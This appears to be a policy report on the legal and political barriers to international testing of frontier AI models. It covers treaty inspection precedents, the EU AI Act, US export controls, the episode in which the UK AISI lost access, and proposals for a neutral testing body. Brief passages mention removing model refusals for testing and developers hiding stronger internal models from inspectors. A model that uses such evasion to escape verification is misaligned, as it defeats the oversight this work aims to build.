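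### How foreign inspectors enter an American chemical plant

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998, and inspectors did not visit commercial plants until 2000. A similar delay in AI testing would leave several generations of models untested.

Under the 1998 act, US officials first ask the plant's owner for consent, which the owner may withhold for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can apply for an administrative warrant. It needs no evidence of wrongdoing but must explain to the judge how the plant was selected. For a challenge inspection, which follows another state's accusation, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The original penalty for obstructing an authorised inspection was at most $25,000, a negligible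 sum for a frontier developer.

The act also protects business secrets by exempting companies' confidential information from public records requests and making it a crime for officials to leak it. An owner who loses a trade secret through an inspector's misconduct can sue the US government. Suing the inspector would rarely work, because the convention gives inspectors immunity much like a diplomat's. The head of the OPCW can waive that immunity, but a company cannot force a waiver. The convention also frees the OPCW from liability when its staff breach confidentiality.

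American lawmakers added two restrictions to the Chemical Weapons Convention that would badly weaken an AI agreement if repeated there. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. The Senate also ratified the convention on the condition that no sample taken in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad, so the OPCW's foreign laboratories cannot check those samples.

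The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access than the standard safeguards agreement, took even longer. The United States signed its version in 1998, Congress passed the implementing statute in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. Owners may again demand a warrant. The American version also excludes activities "with direct national security significance" and the locations and information associated with them, and American officials decide what qualifies. In an AI treaty, the same wording could exclude the models that a rival most wanted tested.

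### What governments can demand now

The European Union has the clearest power to compel a test. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the Union (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The Commission may appoint independent experts to conduct the evaluation. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and must give the developer its reasons and a deadline (Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*).

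These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Draft procedural rules would have let the Commission inspect model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

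The AI Office began by sending developers formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

In principle, the Commission could appoint a neutral body's testers as its independent experts. This would give them a legal right of access that no other current law offers. But they would be working for the Commission, for the purposes of EU law, and the act's confidentiality rules would restrict what they could tell the US or Chinese government. The act also exempts military systems and research on models that are not yet on the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release,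 but its authority over models that companies keep for internal use is much less certain.

American arrangements are voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models qualify. This section of the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval.

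The administration finished the details of the scheme on 3 August but did not disclose the document or the measures it would use (Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny. That pressure helps the American government but gives foreign states no rights. According to CFR, companies currently grant access one release at a time under nondisclosure agreements. Those agreements could stop an American tester from sharing results with a treaty body.

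The White House accord of 29 September added outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, promised internal controls, independent assessments and reviews by a board committee. President Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce them, and Congress remained deadlocked over legislation (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but they set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

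China does compel developers to undergo checks, but mainly for harmful content rather than dangerous capabilities. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and require a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Officials can demand that the company explain its training data and give technical help with an inspection. The accompanying technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, largely about politically forbidden content, discrimination and other harmful answers, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into networks. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms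 to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

Britain has a well-regarded testing institute but no power to make developers use it.

| Jurisdiction | Can the government compel a test? | Which models | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, since August 2026 | General-purpose models on the EU market | A fine, and possibly loss of the market |
| United States | No | Those that developers choose to submit | No set penalty, but a risk of official pressure |
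| China | Yes | Public services that could influence opinion | The company cannot lawfully offer the service |
| United Kingdom | No | Those that developers choose to submit | None in law |

None of these arrangements requires a developer to submit a model so that a rival state can learn the test results. However, the European and Chinese laws show that governments can require access to private models for their own purposes.

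### Export controls on access

The US government cannot make a developer submit a model for testing, but it has stopped one from sharing its models with foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

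Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. A person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release (Miami Herald). If so, passing a government's voluntary test did not protect the developer from a later directive by the same government. Anthropic objected that the directive did not specify the security concern, and called for a transparent process set out in law (AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)). Commerce first exempted listed organisations and their foreign employees, then withdrew the controls on 30 June.

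Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce often sends companies private letters requiring export licences, but considers the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented. The directive's legal basis is doubtful. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a prompt and reads the answer has probably not received the technology, because they never see the weights or the code. The government could reply that foreign developers can use many answers to train an imitation. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive, and the controls ended a week later.

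The distinction between weights and answers affects where an international test could take place. Shipping an American developer's weights to a sealed facility in Singapore would clearly be an export. A foreign tester who examined the weights inside the United States would probably also need a licence, and if the tester were Chinese, the law would treat this as an export to China. A tester who only sent prompts would be less likely to need a licence, as would one whose test ran in an American enclave that released only the result. But tests with such limited access can give weaker evidence.

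China also restricts exports of some AI technologies, including certain recommendation algorithms, and its data laws limit what companies can send to foreign authorities. Each country's implementing legislation would therefore need to grant a standing licence for every approved test and every accepted tester. Otherwise, either government could block a test by issuing a letter, or use licences to exclude testers it could not refuse under the treaty.

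### Britain's loss of access in September 2026

Leading American developers had voluntarily given the UK's AISI access to their models before release since the institute's early days. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, and announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

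On 24 September Politico reported the reason: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official said the White House wanted to go first "because they're American companies" and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). President Trump and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had met in New York two days before the story appeared.

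On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed the decision. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian summary of the story, says the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and that the institute would again see models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release. The White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The institute's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, supports the claim that access resumed but does not show that the institute tested the model before release.

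Anthropic apparently complied with a White House request without a court order or a new export rule, only three months after a Commerce letter had led it to switch off two of its models. Britain's access still depended on American permission, even though Britain is a close ally with an experienced institute. It regained access by having a minister lobby for it, an approach China could hardly expect to work.

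The American position was milder than a ban, since it concerned who tested first, but a delay can still make a test much less useful. If the US government took its full 30 days and the developer then released the model immediately, a foreign tester would start only after the model was public. A treaty should let both tests run at the same time, or at least set a date after which the home state could no longer withhold the model from the foreign tester.

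A British law requiring access would have helped only in part. If Britain ordered Anthropic to submit a model and the United States refused an export licence, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market. The European Commission could face the same conflict when it uses Article 92. The conflict would be removed only if the developer's home state were obliged to allow access and that obligation were written into its law.

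### Warrants, engineers and compensation

American law would not let foreign testers enter a data centre unannounced. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as selling alcohol and firearms, but AI has no comparable history of regulation.

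Routine AI tests could follow the chemical weapons procedure. If the treaty required a test of every model above a set level of ability, the government could easily show a judge that it had not singled out one company. A surprise inspection would be harder to arrange. State B might suspect, based on an intercepted message that it would not show to an American court, that a developer was hiding a stronger model. Without that evidence, a judge might find no probable cause.

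A warrant would also achieve less at an AI developer than at a chemical plant. An inspector can take a sample from a tank without much help, but an AI tester needs the developer's engineers to load the model, supply computing power and perhaps remove its refusals. In 2016 Apple fought an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled how much help it could demand from a company's engineers. An AI statute should therefore specify the help that a developer has to give, and set fines large enough to make developers comply.

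In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The government may therefore have to pay compensation if it discloses secrets it promised to keep confidential. It generally owes nothing if the company submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure, so an AI statute could specify that the receiving state will learn the threshold verdict, while promising to protect the weights, code and transcripts.

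If an inspector stole a model's weights, the developer might claim billions of dollars. Under the approach of the 1998 chemical weapons act, American taxpayers would pay such a claim, because the inspector would have immunity. The treaty could instead create a compensation fund paid for by its members and require the testing body to waive immunity for deliberate theft. Members would have to define theft narrowly, or a state could threaten to prosecute inspectors whose findings it disliked.

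### Classified models

Both American precedents let the government keep inspectors away from national security work. Without a similar exception, the Senate would be unlikely to approve an AI treaty. But a developer may sell the same model to the public and to the armed forces. If military use were enough to exempt a model, a government could exempt any model from inspection by installing a copy on a classified network.

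A narrower exception could cover places, uses and military data, but not the weights of a model that the company also keeps outside classified systems. The testers would examine the outside copy without learning how the armed forces used theirs. This testing would not include models that a government had built for itself or trained further on secret data. The treaty would have to exclude such models explicitly, so that the receiving state did not mistake a clean report on commercial models for a report on all models.

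The test results may also be secret. CFR expects a body that tests frontier models to produce findings that are sensitive for national security. American law also treats much information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment someone produces it, so it could be illegal to show a foreigner a model's answers to test questions about nuclear weapons. The implementing legislation would have to authorize in advance the release of the verdict on whether a model crossed the threshold, even if the transcripts could not be released.

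### Testing as the price of a market

A government can also make testing a condition of selling a model, which avoids some of these legal problems because a company can decline the test by staying out of the market. The Supreme Court said in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that the government may often require access for inspections in return for a benefit such as a permit, without owing compensation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of this in July 2026. According to CFR, developers would first submit models voluntarily to an American standards body, and testing would later become a condition of deployment in the United States.

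A government can also use market access to influence foreign companies that it cannot easily search or prosecute. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU. The largest fine under the AI Act for refusing access would be $1.5 billion, but leaving the European market would cost the developer $10 billion in sales every year. The developer would probably accept a test unless it thought the test would expose something worth more than those sales.

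The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have little power to make each other's developers submit models by restricting market access. The leading American developers do not offer their models in mainland China, so China cannot threaten them with the loss of that market. The United States could bar Chinese AI services, but people could still download Chinese models whose weights are already public. Other countries may have more influence, because American and Chinese companies both want customers in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. If enough of those countries required a report from the neutral testing body before a model went on sale, developers from both sides would have a commercial reason to submit their models. The trade-based certification schemes would put somewhat similar pressure on states.

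Developers' home governments would still have to allow them to submit their models. The June export order and the request about British testers both kept models from foreigners who wanted to use or examine them, despite the developers' commercial interest in sharing. Market access also gives no leverage over a model that a company never sells. A developer could offer a weaker model for testing and sale while using a stronger one internally to write software or conduct research. To reach the stronger model, the home state would need a law that covered development and internal use and penalized a company that concealed the model.

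## Which governments and companies would accept such a body

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had agreed to let an international body test its companies' models. Most of the governments that have asked for a similar body have few leading developers of their own.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. Finally, it calls on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set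 standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the Finnish president's office in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included two from Finland and the president of the European Commission. A day later, the signatories were 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

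The third request comes close to proposing a neutral testing body but does not specify the body's main job. An institution could "enable verification" by testing models itself, auditing national institutes or only publishing methods. Convening states after a crossing would leave the response to governments, as most of the academic designs do. The signatories also promised only to explore the idea.

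Their support is still useful. The European Commission can already compel developers to give it access to models on the EU market. The list also includes Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which are neither members of the network of national testing institutes nor treaty allies of the United States. Such countries could supply testers whom China might accept.

### What Washington has resisted and what it has accepted

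The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026. On 1 September, before a ministers' meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that Washington objects to the institutions themselves, whatever rules they might write. Canada signalled that it would argue for giving more weight to public trust and safety.

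The meeting ended in agreement the next day, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the ministers endorsed principles meant to speed up innovation, investment and economic growth. Rivals can evidently agree on a text about new technology when it requires little of them.

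The American position on exchanging information with China was more flexible. On 20 September, after talks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI, although the headline of Sedensky (2026), *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, credits both countries with the proposal. Presidents Trump and Xi met later that week, and the two countries decided that month to set up a channel for AI incidents.

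States can accept incident notification much more easily than testing, because each decides for itself what counts as an incident and what to say about it, and neither admits the other's inspectors. Notification would miss a dangerous model that had not yet caused an incident. But a working notification channel would be useful to a testing body, which needs a quick and secure way to tell both governments whether a model has crossed a threshold.

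President Trump softened his tone in the autumn but did not settle the question. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The administration has persuaded six American companies to hire outside auditors. It has accepted voluntary checks at home and direct exchanges with Beijing, while resisting international oversight. None of its later statements withdrew the September position on new bodies.

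### Beijing's preferred channels

China has been much more willing to propose international institutions, especially ones it would lead. Asia Society lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, its action plan of July 2025 and its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which would be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted the organization at a summit of Pacific Rim countries in November 2025. Asia Society expects Beijing to steer any talks with Washington towards these channels and the UN.

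China's enthusiasm is weak evidence that it would submit its own companies' models. Supporting a UN process requires almost nothing of China until someone asks to test an unreleased Chinese model with its refusals removed. The US government would also be unlikely to accept an organisation based in Shanghai as neutral, even if its staff were independent.

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. Access to models causes particular suspicion. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers say they cannot assess a system's safety without access to it, which officials in Washington can easily take as a demand for American technology. To Beijing, American developers look like part of the national security state because they cooperate closely with their government.

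A neutral testing body could ease both worries, but only if Beijing trusted the people who produced the results.

### Who can test and who can decide

Political will would not be enough, because the officials who could agree to a test rarely understand it. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both governments.

| Job | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, and the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological risks | Several research institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
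| Assessing security threats | The NSA and other intelligence and cyber agencies | The ministries of state security and public security, and the armed forces |
| Approving a model's release | No agency | The Cyberspace Administration, for public services |
| Talking to the other side | The Treasury, with the State Department | The foreign ministry, and He Lifeng on trade |
| Settling disputes between agencies | The White House | Xi and the top party leadership |

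CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it depends on voluntary agreements and political favour. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the administration carried out its new executive order. A foreign government that made a deal with CAISI could not be sure of dealing with the same people or the same policy a year later.

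The US Energy Department's testing has been less visible. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in top-secret conditions to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. These testers probably have the most useful American experience of keeping both a model and a test secret, and they are probably the ones Washington would be least willing to lend.

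China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, although several of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner. The foreign ministry can speak for China in international talks but cannot direct the security, industrial and military agencies that would have to carry out an agreement.

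The first official US-China talks on AI, which diplomats and White House staff led in Geneva in May 2024, show how fragile such a channel can be. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the channel did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society mainly blames the lack of participants with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. That is plausible, though a new president might have dropped the talks regardless of who attended.

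A neutral testing body could close part of this gap, because both governments could rely on its staff instead of each building a complete testing service. Each government would still need an office that can order a developer to cooperate and a few specialists who can judge the body's methods. Neither CAISI nor the Shanghai AI Laboratory could make a company take a test, even if they agreed on a perfect one. Bessent and He Lifeng might be able to get a test approved, but they would need specialists to tell them whether it worked.

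Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce a loose set of arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty. It suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with than cyber attacks, because neither the United States nor China wants third parties to gain such weapons, while each suspects the other of hacking. An official Chinese framework from September 2025 already names these dangers, along with loss of control over AI. American secrecy law would complicate joint testing of AI models for nuclear risks, so biology may be the easiest place to start.

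### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring the two sides together. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an "honest broker" in September. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham hopes to end it with an agreement called the Manchester Compact.

He set out four guardrails on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

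1. People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail matters most for a testing body. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He did not say who would employ them or whether a foreign government would see their findings. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

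The British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids passing rules that might clash with a later agreement, but it also means Britain will be asking other countries to accept checks that it cannot legally require at home.

Politico, as summarised by the Greek news site Enikos (2026), reports that Britain first wants agreement on technical standards, and that it faces disagreements within its government, American reservations and Chinese ambitions. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that success requires the support of both Washington and Beijing. Burnham has admitted that a system acceptable to both will not be easy to build, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a Russian report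 on an article in *The Economist*.

The G20 cannot compel its members and normally works by consensus, so either rival could keep a testing body out of the compact. Agreed standards would still be useful, because if the members settled how to run and report a capability test, a later body could start with that method instead of negotiating one.

The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), so the summit had produced no result as of early December. The United States will chair it and then hand over to Britain, whose summit is due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. If developers keep releasing models at their 2026 pace, they will have released several more generations by then.

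### What companies have signed and what they allow

Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta and SpaceX did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Britain, France and Japan signed, although none had joined the September call when the Dutch government published it.

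The developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise by continuing to choose its own evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the commitments lack teeth.

The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public store that could hold testing tools and results. This would help smaller countries learn how to test. A treaty body could borrow the format but would have to keep its own tasks out of the store.

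OpenAI went further in public in May 2026, when it supported an international body led by the United States with China as a member. This shows that a leading developer can accept Chinese membership, but American leadership would defeat the body's purpose for China. If the United States chose the director or controlled the budget, China would have as much reason to doubt a report on an American model as it has now.

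The main American developers already accept a lot of outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all allow CAISI to evaluate their models, and some have let private evaluators into their offices. The developers keep more control over what outsiders may publish. Liam Byrne, a British member of Parliament, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Chinese developers appear to have less experience with outside testing. Asia Society describes good relations between them and China's safety association, but gives no sign that testers work inside the companies as closely as CAISI's do in the United States.

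These arrangements show that companies can accept testing and still release models. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a body that reports to a rival state, because a developer can end a voluntary arrangement it dislikes, and its own government is usually the only one that learns the sensitive results.

About 400 scientists signed a joint letter about such a body in October 2026. The sceptics include Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher in Russia. The letter does not bind any government, but Russian doubts could matter if the question went to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

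### Where the body could sit

The quality that makes a host acceptable to one rival can make it look biased to the other. The table gives a rough judgement of the main candidates as of December 2026.

| Host | Could Washington see it as neutral? | Could Beijing see it as neutral? | Testing experience at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UN agency | Unlikely while it opposes new oversight bodies | Probably | None |
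| Network of national institutes | Probably, since it is a member | Only if China joined on equal terms | High |
| United Kingdom | Probably | Unlikely | Very high |
| Singapore | Possibly | Possibly | Moderate |
| Private institute hired by both | Possibly, if it had no ties to China | Possibly, if it had no ties to the United States | Depends on whom it hired |

A UN agency would have the broadest membership and would suit China's stated preference for UN channels. The General Assembly could vote to create one over American opposition, but the agency would then have no American models to test. It would also have to recruit all its experts. The UN is more likely to be useful later, to administer a testing method that the United States and China had already tried.

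The network of institutes already exists, so expanding it would not directly contradict Washington's objection to new bodies. The signatories in Paris also want the network to make test results easier to compare. But China would be joining a group that the United States helped to found and Britain coordinates, and most of the other members are American allies. China would need at least an equal say over methods and the choice of testers. The network would also need a new mandate, because its members now study how to measure AI and do not inspect one another's companies.

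Britain has the most experienced institute, AISI, but from China's point of view it is not independent. The White House interrupted AISI's early access to American models in September. Britain is also a military ally of the United States, and its cooperation on testing overlaps with defence. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out plans to share testing methods between the two countries' institutes and to look for chances to develop AI for their armed forces together. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether knowledge gained from testing a Chinese model would stay with the testers. Britain therefore seems better suited to convening talks and training staff than to running the tests.

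Singapore has better relations with both sides, which is why Hausenloy and colleagues suggested it as a site for their proposed international developer. Its institute has led joint tests and helped evaluate a Google model without seeing the weights. Singapore's small size would matter less if it provided only the building, legal protection and guards, while the body recruited its staff from many countries. Even so, the United States and China would each want proof that the other's intelligence services could not reach the facility.

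A private institute could start soonest, because the two governments could hire it by contract without ratifying a treaty. The US government has already accepted private auditors for its own companies. The contract would need to fix the fees in advance, split them equally and forbid either side from withholding payment after a bad result. The institute would have to be registered in a third country, because one based in the United States would be subject to American export controls and court orders, and one based in China would be subject to Chinese data laws. Its staff would not have the immunity of treaty inspectors unless the host country granted it.

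A trial could combine the last two options by using a private institute, registered in Singapore and paid by both governments, with a short list of testers that each had approved. It could begin with older American and Chinese models whose weights are public, so that neither side risked a secret. If both governments accepted the results, they would have some reason to let the same people test a closed model. If one of them rejected a result, outside experts could download the model and repeat the test to check whether the complaint was fair.
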